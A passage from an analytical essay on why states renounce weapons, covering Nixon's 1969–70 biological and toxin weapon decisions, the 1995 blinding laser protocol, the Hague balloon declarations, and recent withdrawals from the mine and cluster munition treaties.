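The war in Vietnam gave Nixon a further reason to make a concession. At the Council meeting, Laird said that tear gas reduced casualties in Vietnam, and Nixon insisted that the country needed it and would use it. In his announcement, Nixon promised that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals, and said he would ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925. He did not mention tear gas or herbicides, but the secret order that Kissinger signed the same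 day exempted both from the promise and directed officials to prepare a statement that the protocol did not prohibit them. Wright regards the decision as partly a compromise with critics, in which Nixon gave up the least useful weapons and kept the ones his forces were using.

Some foreign governments were not persuaded. That same month, Sweden introduced a resolution at the United Nations stating that the protocol prohibited using any chemical in war for its toxic effects on people, animals or plants. Only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it.

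#### The poor man's atomic bomb

Some strategists wanted the United States to abandon biological weapons in order to discourage other countries from acquiring them. The Council's staff believed that almost any industrial country could make them. Only a few powers had nuclear weapons, which were expensive and difficult to make, and a cheap weapon that could kill as many people would reduce those powers' advantage. Han Swyter, a former Pentagon adviser, told a symposium at the National Academy of Sciences in October 1969 that the spread of such weapons would diminish American power, so the country had a strong incentive to discourage it.

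The argument makes strategic sense, and Wright thinks it may have been decisive. But according to the minutes, nobody made it at the meeting on 18 November. It may have influenced people who had read it elsewhere, but there is much less evidence for that than for the influence of redundancy or public criticism.

A government that wants to discourage other countries from acquiring a weapon has reason to call it useless. Nixon declared that biological weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences and might produce global epidemics. Tucker calls this demonstrably false, because the agents in the American arsenal did not pass from person to person, so they could not have caused a global epidemic, and the trials had shown that their behaviour was fairly predictable. Tucker suspects that Nixon was sending other countries a misleading message that the weapons were not worth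 the effort.

This argument has some merit, but Nixon's advisers made similar claims in top-secret papers that no foreign government was meant to read. DuBridge raised the possibility of epidemics in private. The advisers seem to have believed much of what Nixon told the public, even where the trials gave them reason to doubt it.

Distinguishing the weapons' killing power from their military usefulness makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. The trials suggested that a biological attack could kill or disable the inhabitants of a city. This capability added little for a country that could already destroy the city with nuclear weapons, but it could be very useful to a country without them. Calling biological weapons useless was therefore roughly accurate for the United States but misleading as advice to other countries.

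Wright mentions another possible motive, which is harder to reconcile with the view that the weapons lost their value before the US gave them up. Some scientists feared that advances in biology would make the weapons more useful. Fred Iklé, who directed the government's arms control agency under Nixon, later told senators that without a ban, worries about new discoveries could lead to secret military competition in a field that ought to stay open. If officials were already thinking this way in 1969, they gave up the weapons partly because they feared the weapons might become more useful. But Iklé testified after the decision, so his testimony is weak evidence of Nixon's reasons.

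### Biological, chemical and toxin weapons compared

Within a few months, Nixon decided what to do about three kinds of weapon, facing the same public criticism and holding the same nuclear arsenal each time. The stock figures in the table come from the papers that Wampler and the National Security Council describe, and from Tucker's list.

| Weapon | American stock | What the Joint Chiefs wanted | Decision |
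|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Five kinds of microbe, including 220 pounds of anthrax | To keep the stock, though they soon gave way | Renounced in November 1969 |
| Toxin | 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin | To keep the option of making and storing toxins | Renounced in February 1970 |
| Chemical | About 30,000 tons of agent, including 13,000 tons of mustard gas | To keep a stock for deterrence | Kept for retaliation |

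Chemical weapons had two advantages over biological ones. Nerve agents act quickly enough to affect a battle in progress. The threat of retaliation with gas also gives an enemy general a reason not to use it first, because his own troops would then have to fight in masks and heavy clothing, though how useful this makes gas in battle is disputed. Supporters argued that without chemical weapons, a president whose soldiers came under gas attack would have to choose between a conventional response that might be inadequate and a nuclear one that might be far too much.

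Much of the public anger in 1969 was about chemicals. Nerve gas had killed the sheep in Utah, the congressional hearings concerned the storage and transport of chemical weapons, and the protests over Vietnam were about tear gas and herbicides. If political pressure alone had decided the matter, Nixon would probably have given up chemical weapons at least as readily as biological ones. He kept them because his military and civilian advisers thought them more useful. This is good evidence for the view that the US gave up biological weapons because they had little military value.

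The evidence is not conclusive, because the Council's staff had doubts about chemical weapons too. They pointed out that the argument for them assumed a war in Europe with gas but without nuclear weapons, and that nobody had said how likely such a war was. American officials also believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons in Europe, but knew almost nothing about its biological weapons. The United States therefore kept chemical weapons partly to deter a rival that had them, and partly to have something to trade away if talks on a ban began.

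#### The decision on toxins

Toxins did not fit neatly into either the biological or the chemical category of weapons. Bacteria produce them, but they are chemicals and cannot multiply in a victim's body. Nixon's announcement in November did not mention them, and members of Congress noticed the omission. On 31 December Kissinger ordered another review.

Michael Guhin of the Council's staff recommended treating toxins as chemical weapons and basing any decision about them on their usefulness. DuBridge agreed that they were chemicals. If this view had prevailed, the government could have kept toxins on the same grounds as nerve gas. The Joint Chiefs wanted to reserve the right to develop and stockpile them, whether produced by bacteria or by chemical synthesis. David Packard, Laird's deputy, reported that the country could not yet make toxins by purely chemical means, and his department favoured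 research into doing so.

On 20 February 1970 Nixon renounced toxin weapons, whether the toxins came from bacteria or were produced chemically. Banning only bacterial toxins would have been consistent with the new policy on biological weapons, but he also gave up the option of future chemical production, which his senior officers had asked him to keep.

This supports the view that governments can restrict a weapon that still has some value. The most likely reason is that exempting toxins would have made the November announcement look insincere. DuBridge had written in December that the government needed the world to keep believing it would carry out its new policy. Once Nixon had taken credit for renouncing germ weapons, keeping a stock of bacterial poisons would have hurt him more politically than it would have in October.

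But the sacrifice was small. Guhin reported that the Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth further research, so even they saw little use for the 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. Nixon gave up a modest military option for a political gain, but he kept 30,000 tons of chemical weapons even though giving them up would have brought the same kind of gain.

### A treaty without inspectors

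The Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Defense Department planned to cut its spending on biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to hand its laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the factory at Pine Bluff to the civilian health department.

Nixon's decision also helped break the deadlock in Geneva. In the spring of 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons and submitted a draft covering only biological weapons. Wright thinks the American renunciation may have played an important part in the change. Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention that September. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons or toxins for hostile purposes, and to destroy any they have.

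The convention has no inspectors. In 1969 Kissinger had warned Nixon that the British draft did not provide for on-site verification, and had advised supporting it only in principle until such questions were resolved. They never were, but the United States signed anyway. It must have found an unverifiable treaty tolerable because it had already given up everything the treaty banned, and because it expected its nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack even if the Soviet Union cheated.

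Nixon had assured the public that American intelligence would watch for surprises. But in his notes for the Council meeting, Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, described his agencies' knowledge of Soviet capabilities as "very limited".

The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly enlarged its programme, begun in 1928, until it was far bigger than the American one had ever been. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, finally admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

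In his history of the American programme, Ed Regis concludes that Nixon's decision was naive and among the grandest failures in recent political history. Tucker, reviewing the book, thinks this is much too harsh. He argues that many more countries would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had gone on making them look respectable. Neither claim is easy to test, though Regis can point to a known violation, while Tucker has to rely on programmes that governments might have started but didn't.

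In 1975 a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small secret stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. Nixon's order also allowed research into offensive techniques where defence required it, so whether an experiment was permitted depended on its purpose, which outsiders could not observe. Wampler reports that such activities led Soviet officials to suspect that the United States had never stopped its weapons programme. This suspicion may help explain why the Soviet Union continued its own programme, but not why it had started that programme four decades earlier.

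Diplomats later tried to add monitoring to the convention. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the resulting protocol because it doubted that inspectors could detect violations and feared that they would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. This is the dilemma of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Compliance with the convention is still in dispute. In yearly reports from 2021 onward, the US State Department has judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. Russia denies this and has accused the United States of military research in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States denies. The State Department's findings rest largely on American intelligence, and the convention gives no independent body the routine power to check them.

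### Redundant for whom?

Biological weapons were redundant for the United States because it had nuclear weapons, which most countries lacked. Under the earlier condition, a country gives up a technology unilaterally when its net value (*g* − *s* − *d*, or its usefulness minus the value of the best substitute and the danger) is less than the political gain from renouncing it (*r*). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a biological arsenal has a usefulness of 8 and a danger of 1 for any country, and that renouncing it brings a political gain of 1. A nuclear power's substitute might be worth 7, which reduces the arsenal's net value to 0, so the country gives it up. A country whose best substitute is worth only 2 keeps the arsenal, because its net value is 5.

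Iraq is an example of the second situation. It signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In the late 1980s, when it had powerful enemies and no nuclear weapons, it produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, and later loaded them into bombs and missile warheads.

Yet more than 100 countries signed the convention, and nearly all of them lacked nuclear weapons, so they cannot have joined because nuclear weapons made biological ones redundant. Most had no biological programme to abandon and probably wanted none, so they lost little by signing and gained a promise from their neighbours. Some may also have shared the revulsion that Tucker describes.

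The Soviet Union is harder to explain. It had a nuclear arsenal comparable to the American one but expanded its biological programme anyway, so nuclear weapons did not automatically make biological ones redundant. Part of the explanation may be that the United States had renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty. The Soviet Union therefore already had the benefit of American restraint (*h* in the inequality) and would lose it by cheating only if it was caught, which was unlikely without inspectors.

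Soviet officers may also have valued the weapons more than American planners did. Even some Americans rated them highly. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme claimed that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a conventional Soviet attack on Western Europe. Helms's notes of 1969 describe a Soviet doctrine of using chemical and biological weapons in a general nuclear war, to retaliate alongside nuclear missiles. American planners considered the same combination and concluded that the missiles made biological weapons unnecessary.

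## Blinding lasers and the protocol of 1995

When governments banned blinding lasers in October 1995, they had almost no record from which to judge what they were giving up, as they had with whale oil and germ weapons. No army had put the lasers into service in significant numbers, so their value could not have fallen before the ban, and the case does not strictly fit the pattern of restraint after a loss of value. It could still support a weaker form of the value-first view, that governments agreed to the ban because they expected little from the weapons. Whether it does depends on what armies thought of blinding lasers in 1995 and on what the protocol let them keep.

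### The weapons in 1995

The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, making the beam about 100,000 times more intense. The resulting burns and bleeding can blind a person for life, and no treatment reverses the damage. Binoculars and gunsights increase the danger because they gather more light.

The US Army's most advanced model was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted onto an M16 rifle. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the Army said the weapon could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. On 31 August 1995 the United States approved a $16.8 million contract for fifty prototypes and 25 low-power training units. The Army planned to buy about 2,500, at $85,000 to $100,000 each. It described the LCMS as a device for finding and disabling enemy optical equipment, not for blinding people. But a laser beam passes through binoculars without damaging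 them and enters the eyes of the person using them.

China North Industries Corporation (Norinco) was more open about its own weapon, the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber", which it showed at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. Norinco claimed that the ZM-87 could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres and dazzle at ten. The weapon weighed nearly 73 pounds with its tripod.

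Besides China and the United States, Israel and five European countries reportedly had laser weapon programmes. The American programme had cost more than $400 million by some estimates. The US Army took two types of laser weapon to the Gulf War in 1991 but used neither.

### What soldiers thought of them

Human Rights Watch interviewed people closely involved in the American programmes and concluded that the weapons' military usefulness was "very limited". In a large armoured battle, long-range guided weapons already did far more. A laser operator could not easily tell whether he had blinded anyone or by how much he had missed, whereas a rifleman can usually see whether he has hit his target. In smaller operations, a laser aimed at a sniper apparently had to be exactly in line with the sniper's scope. Size, weight, cost and unreliability were further drawbacks. As late as July 1995, the Army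 acknowledged that it had not worked out specific tactics for laser weapons.

Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, so it had a reason to judge the weapons useless. Pentagon officials gave a similar assessment, but only after they had changed their policy. William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, found little support for blinding among senior officers, and Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

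Earlier evidence is more favourable to the weapons. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, cites military studies from the early 1980s that described lasers as a highly effective way to strengthen a force. The Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat. In 1994 a general at the Army's infantry school said many of the American lasers would be ideal for peacekeeping and other operations short of war. Britain put a dazzling laser on warships and reportedly used it against attacking pilots in the Falklands War, but later discarded it. The armed forces seem to have disagreed about whether they wanted laser weapons, and none seems to have depended on them.

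### From a Swedish proposal to a protocol

According to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995), Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international conference of the Red Cross to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. Doswald-Beck, who was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls that a few interested states objected and most others thought the weapons were science fiction.

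The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts examined whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons and what the beams would do to the eye. They also compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries attended in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but the vast majority favoured a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

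Governments got an opportunity to negotiate a laser protocol when France requested a review of the convention in 1993. The review was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, and Sweden had to press persistently to leave room for other subjects. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but the conference seemed likely to require consensus, which would let a single country block it.

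The American delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a protocol would create for the legitimate use of lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". He was defending range-finders and target markers, which armies used every day, more than weapons for blinding people.

Over the next eight months the pressure on Washington grew. The ICRC was already circulating a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to Perry on 31 July to urge a change of policy. On 1 September, the day after the LCMS contract, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations for a ban.

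The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. China had not said whether it would support a protocol, but the next day its delegate declared that he was ready to negotiate. Delegates settled the text on 5 October, the same day the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the LCMS programme. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

### What the protocol forbids and what it leaves open

The protocol has four short substantive articles. Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through glasses or contact lenses. It also forbids transferring such weapons to anyone, including non-state groups. France had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The ICRC persuaded delegates to define the word, so the ban in the United Nations' *Protocol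 on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers weapons designed to blind "as one of their combat functions".

Article 2 requires states using any laser system to take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people. An earlier draft had forbidden using laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder might face a war crimes charge. Germany replied that governments should worry more about the victims. The final wording places the duty on states, not on individual soldiers.

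Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". A few delegations added those words in informal talks on the evening of 3 October.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to being unable to see at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. An eye specialist had told delegates that this test suited cataracts, which blur vision, but was irrelevant to laser injuries, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could judge violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed one too.

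Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

| What the protocol leaves open | What states could keep | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental blinding | Range-finders and target markers | Many are powerful enough to blind someone |
| Lasers against optics | Devices that disable enemy sights and sensors | The beam blinds a person using binoculars |
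| Temporary dazzling | Lasers that disorient people or warn them off | A beam that dazzles at a distance can blind close up |
| Production | Research and stockpiles, without inspections | A state may build weapons that it may not use |

The exceptions protected most of what armies valued in lasers. In his September statement, Perry had called laser systems "absolutely vital to our modern military". Britain warned that the stricter draft of Article 2 would force it to limit its ordinary lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. In the earlier inequality, the exceptions reduced the usefulness that states had to give up (*g*) and left them good substitutes (*s*).

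The protocol's most disputed provision is its exception for optics. Arkin reads the text as prohibiting only lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding a soldier through his binoculars is deliberate and therefore cannot be incidental. In November 1995 a US Army lawyer went further and wrote that the conference had banned blinding soldiers en masse but not blinding an individual enemy. Perry rejected that reading in May 1996 and added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use.

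### Why governments agreed

The landmine talks at the same conference are the best evidence that the low usefulness of blinding lasers mattered. Largely the same governments negotiated the landmine and laser texts under the same rules. Delegates had come to Vienna mainly to restrict mines, which many armies relied on, but they agreed only on lasers, which no army relied on. When they revised the landmine rules in May 1996, they allowed armies to go on using undetectable mines for a period that might exceed a decade, according to Goldblat's *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*.

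However, low usefulness does not explain the timing. The usefulness of the LCMS did not change between 31 August and 1 September, and the United States had opposed a protocol in January, when the weapons were no better. In the meantime, campaigners, the press and Congress had made opposition harder. Also, nobody would have spent years trying to ban a weak weapon unless they had some other objection to it.

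That objection concerned the injury itself. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but a blinded soldier never does. Peters, who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, disputes the claim that blinding is kinder than killing, noting that rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit. Most soldiers blinded by a laser would therefore have survived being shot. Still, the ICRC found that many officials had trouble accepting any limit on the harm an army may do to enemy soldiers in battle, and US Army lawyers held in 1988 and again in 1994 that blinding them was lawful.

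Officers had a more practical reason to worry about their own troops. No goggles gave full protection, because a laser can change its wavelength. The Marine Corps warned that its men risked permanent blindness whenever they looked at the enemy through binoculars or range-finders, so an army with a lot of this equipment was at greater risk. Participants at one ICRC meeting were told that rich countries could keep the weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. An army that expects its enemies to get the same weapon gains more from a ban (a higher *h*). But the same fear can lead to an arms race, and the Marines had responded to the threat by asking for a laser weapon of their own. They could be safer without one only if other countries gave theirs up too, which made China's agreement important.

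The narrow drafting addressed the objection Matheson had raised in January. The ICRC had proposed banning blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Article 1 instead followed Perry's policy closely, and the exceptions protected the lasers the United States wanted to keep.

Yet the United States gave up more than the protocol clearly required. In 1994 an Army lawyer had written that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect the LCMS, because its main effect was on optical equipment. The Pentagon cancelled the programme anyway. It also promised to observe the protocol "at all times", although the text did not expressly cover civil wars. A government looking only for loopholes would probably have used that gap. Perry said he wanted to lead by example and stop the weapons from spreading. This was easier because few of his generals would defend the weapon.

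Governments negotiated a ban because of the injury the lasers caused and the campaign against them, but the last opponents gave way because the weapons were of little use and the ban was narrowly drafted. If the LCMS had been as important to the US Army as its range-finders, the United States would probably have blocked the protocol or insisted on another exception. Governments still gave up a possible future advantage, since Human Rights Watch expected lasers to become lighter and more powerful.

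### Membership and compliance

The protocol came into force in July 1998 and had 111 parties in March 2025, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Peters cites a Pentagon plan that named Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria as interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons. Of these five, only Iraq has joined the parent convention. The other four are not parties to the protocol, although Iran spoke in favour of a ban in 1994.

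*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum by Human Rights Watch, reported no breaches of the protocol and said that nobody, including states outside it, had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. This can be true only of mass production and of weapons built to blind. Prototypes certainly existed, and American military intelligence thought that lasers had probably injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, possibly because troops deliberately aimed range-finders at them.

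The protocol has no inspectors. Austria proposed that parties should consult one another about problems, but delegates ran out of time to discuss it. A state could therefore store blinding lasers secretly, and would not be breaking the protocol if it had built them itself. Using them on a large scale would be harder to hide, because many soldiers would be blinded.

### A precedent for autonomous weapons?

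Human Rights Watch wrote the 2015 memorandum to persuade the parties to the same convention to ban fully autonomous weapons, which operate without meaningful human control. It argued that both kinds of weapon offend the public conscience, threaten civilians and could spread cheaply to terrorists and repressive governments. It also argued that a ban need not hold back useful technology. Armies kept developing laser-guided weapons after 1995, and surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight. A ban on autonomous weapons could likewise allow self-driving cars and remotely controlled drones.

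Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon and would not have changed warfare much, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform it. It concludes that a ban on autonomous weapons is all the more urgent. That may be so, but the case against the precedent starts from the same differences, because armies will be reluctant to give up a weapon that could transform warfare. Crootof had already forecast that a ban was unlikely to succeed.

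A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to draft. The negotiators in 1995 could exempt nearly every laser that armies valued and still have something left to ban. If armies want autonomous weapons because they work without a human operator, exempting the useful ones would leave very little to prohibit.

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so governments could still act before anyone used them, as they had with blinding lasers. That opportunity may have passed, since The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets on their own.

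The chairman of a group of government experts told a meeting at the United Nations (2026) that on 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a report that sets out elements of a possible agreement but leaves its legal form open. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, 128 countries agreed on the text, which affirms the need for meaningful human control. The convention has 128 parties, so the figure probably reflects the consensus rule more than active support. Campaigners complain that the text does not deal properly with weapons designed to strike people, and that the United States and Russia worked to weaken it.

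Governments are due to decide in November 2026 whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate. In January 1995, a protocol on blinding lasers had 25 supporters, but the United States objected and it was not agreed. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons still works by consensus, so even 70 states cannot adopt a treaty under it if a major military power refuses.

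## What happens to a ban when the technology becomes useful again

If governments ban a technology because they lose little by giving it up, they would be expected to abandon the ban once the technology is worth having. The 1899 declaration against bombing from balloons and the recent withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munition treaties are good tests of this, because in both cases the weapon's military value rose after governments had agreed to restrict it. Two cases already covered are poor tests, because the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start and Japan, which returned to commercial whaling in 2019, had never stopped wanting the meat.

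### The balloon declaration of 1899

At the first Hague peace conference, Russia proposed a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by similar means". Balloons at the time went wherever the wind took them. When Austria sent small ones carrying bombs against Venice in 1849, some drifted back over the Austrian lines. Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a detailed study of the negotiations, finds no record of anyone bombing from a balloon in the decades before the conference, even as an experiment.

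Most civilian delegates thought powered flight fanciful, but the military delegates had reason to expect progress. A French airship had flown under electric power in 1884. In 1897 an aluminium airship made headway against a strong wind in Germany before it crashed, and by 1899 Count Zeppelin was building his first airship. The US Army had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 towards a flying machine that could carry a man.

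A sub-commission approved the permanent ban over the objections of France, Britain and Romania. William Crozier, an American captain, then persuaded the full commission to limit it to five years. He argued that the delegates had no experience of the weapons they proposed to ban permanently. Drifting balloons might kill bystanders without helping either army, he said, but an airship that could be steered might destroy only the points that decided a battle. The Russian delegate wanted at least ten years but accepted five to make the vote unanimous.

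The time limit in the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* is unusually good evidence for the value-first view, because the delegates explained it before anyone knew how aircraft would develop. They gave up a weapon that did not work and reserved the right to use it if it ever did. The ban expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, which does not list Britain as a party. China ratified the declaration in November 1904, less than ten months before it expired.

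### The vote of 1907

When the second Hague conference met in 1907, Belgium proposed renewing the ban. By then France had an airship in military service, and French officers had already held bombing trials. By Royse's figures, the airship could carry about 1,000 pounds of bombs and had a range of action of 140 miles. The French delegate Louis Renault told the conference that "one cannot forbid in advance the right to profit by new discoveries".

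In committee, 30 powers supported Belgium's proposal, five opposed it and nine abstained, according to *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper report from that August on Papers Past. Germany was among the 30, but only on condition that every power agreed, and France had already refused. Germany voted against the proposal in the full conference. The table uses Royse's account of each power's aircraft and vote.

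| Power | Strength in the air in 1907 | Position on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| France | First | Against |
| Germany | Second | Against, after conditional support |
| Russia | Third | Against, though it had proposed the ban in 1899 |
| Italy | Fourth | Voted for renewal but never signed |
| Austria-Hungary | Weak | For |
| Japan | Almost none | Abstained because the military powers disagreed |
| Britain | Negligible | For, until a third conference met |
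| United States | Negligible | For |

Russia and Britain had switched positions on the ban. Russia proposed it after its own airship experiments had failed, but opposed it once it had a growing air force. Britain objected to a permanent ban in 1899 and did not join the temporary one, but by 1907 it supported a ban because it feared that airships could fly over its navy and cross the Channel.

Royse was defending his rule that states do not restrict effective weapons, and he tends to discount any motive but military advantage. When a Dutch general said in 1899 that not every means of war was permissible, or a Russian delegate said in 1907 that bombs from the air would probably do no more damage than artillery, Royse looked for the interest behind the argument. But the votes follow air strength closely enough to support him even without his reading of anyone's motives.

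Britain's vote complicates the value-first view. The British wanted a ban because they expected aircraft to be valuable to other countries. A more effective weapon also makes a rival's restraint worth more (*h* in the earlier inequality), so it can create supporters of a ban as well as opponents. But those supporters can do little if the states that have the weapon refuse to take part.

The conference adopted a renewed declaration, to last until the close of a third peace conference. Twenty-seven of the 44 states signed it, and 15 of those ratified it, according to the same database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907). Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify. The declaration applied only to wars between its parties and stopped applying once a non-party joined the war. Because France, Germany and Russia were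 not parties, it had no force in the First World War, when all the main belligerents bombed enemy cities. Italy, which had not signed, had already dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911.

France had meanwhile secured a milder rule, which regulated the weapon's targets where governments had earlier prohibited the weapon itself. The conference extended the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns to attacks from the air by adding the words "by any means whatsoever".

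The balloon case is an imperfect test because the original ban was never broken and expired on schedule. Aircraft had also never been useful before 1899, so they were gaining value for the first time rather than regaining it.

The ban on attack balloons is only now being tested. The 1907 declaration is still formally in force because the third peace conference never met. Ukraine, which is not a party, has sent balloons with satellite positioning and explosives into Russia, and in December 2025 some carried attack drones as far as Moscow. Ted Richard, a US Air Force lawyer, describes them in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) as cheap and possibly effective. He urges the United States to withdraw from the declaration so that it can use such weapons without being accused of breaking the law. For more than a century, the United States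 had so little use for attack balloons that it never needed to withdraw, though it announced in May 1942 that it would not observe the declaration during the war.

### Why many states gave up mines and cluster munitions

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close. A cluster munition scatters many bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later, as mines do. The Mine Ban Convention, signed in Ottawa in December 1997, forbids its members to use, make, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does the same for most cluster munitions.

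The campaigns for both treaties were about dead and maimed civilians, but campaigners also argued that armies could manage without the weapons. In 1996 the ICRC published a study of 26 conflicts which concluded that antipersonnel mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome. The ICRC wanted a ban, so it was not neutral. But that year 15 retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

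Few European governments in 1997 expected an invasion, and minefields are mainly used to defend long land borders. The treaties also allowed substitutes. Armies may keep mines that only a vehicle sets off, and charges that a soldier fires by hand when he sees the enemy. The cluster munitions treaty exempts shells that carry fewer than ten submunitions if each one seeks out a single target and can destroy itself.

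Most states that expected to need landmines or cluster munitions did not join the treaties banning them. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas have joined neither treaty. The American government wanted mines particularly to defend South Korea. Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined the mine treaty only in 2012, and Poland ratified it the same year. Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia did not join the cluster treaty.

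### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strengthened the military case for mines and cluster munitions. In 2023 dense Russian minefields helped stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the United States began supplying Ukraine with cluster shells because ordinary ones were running short. Five countries on Russia's western side then left one or both of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Withdrawal from either treaty takes effect six months after the Secretary-General of the United Nations receives notice.

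| Country | Treaty | Notice received | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The governments gave openly military reasons. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. They said the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed the freedom to choose new weapons. Two weeks later Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced his government's plan to withdraw, saying it would give the country more ways to prepare for a worse security environment. Lithuania had given similar reasons for its earlier withdrawal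 from the cluster munitions treaty, pointing out that Russia was using these weapons in Ukraine while Lithuania had barred itself from using them.

The value-first view predicts these decisions. The countries accepted the bans when invasion seemed unlikely and left when it seemed possible. How much value antipersonnel mines had gained is harder to judge, because the minefields in Ukraine also contain many anti-vehicle mines, which all treaty members may use. The antipersonnel mines contribute mainly by making it dangerous for soldiers to clear a path on foot.

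### The states that stayed

About 160 countries still belong to the mine treaty and more than 110 to the cluster munitions treaty, from which only Lithuania has withdrawn. Most of these countries have no powerful neighbour likely to invade, so mines are worth no more to them now than when they joined. Although membership remains high, it is therefore little evidence that these countries would keep the bans if they came under threat.

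Norway borders Russia in the Arctic and has stayed in the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision to leave the mine treaty and argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for others to use them. Norway had hosted the mine treaty negotiations and initiated the cluster munitions treaty, so leaving would have embarrassed it more than most countries. Its border with Russia is also only about 200 kilometres long, so it has less ground to mine and less to gain from having mines. Both factors would make Norway more likely to stay, and their effects can't be distinguished from this case alone.

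Ukraine belongs to the mine treaty and needs antipersonnel mines more than any other member. In late 2024 it accepted them from the United States, although the treaty forbids members to acquire them. A member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected. The rule on wartime withdrawal was meant for this situation, and it has kept Ukraine formally in the treaty but has not stopped it from obtaining mines.

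### Did stigma make leaving costly?

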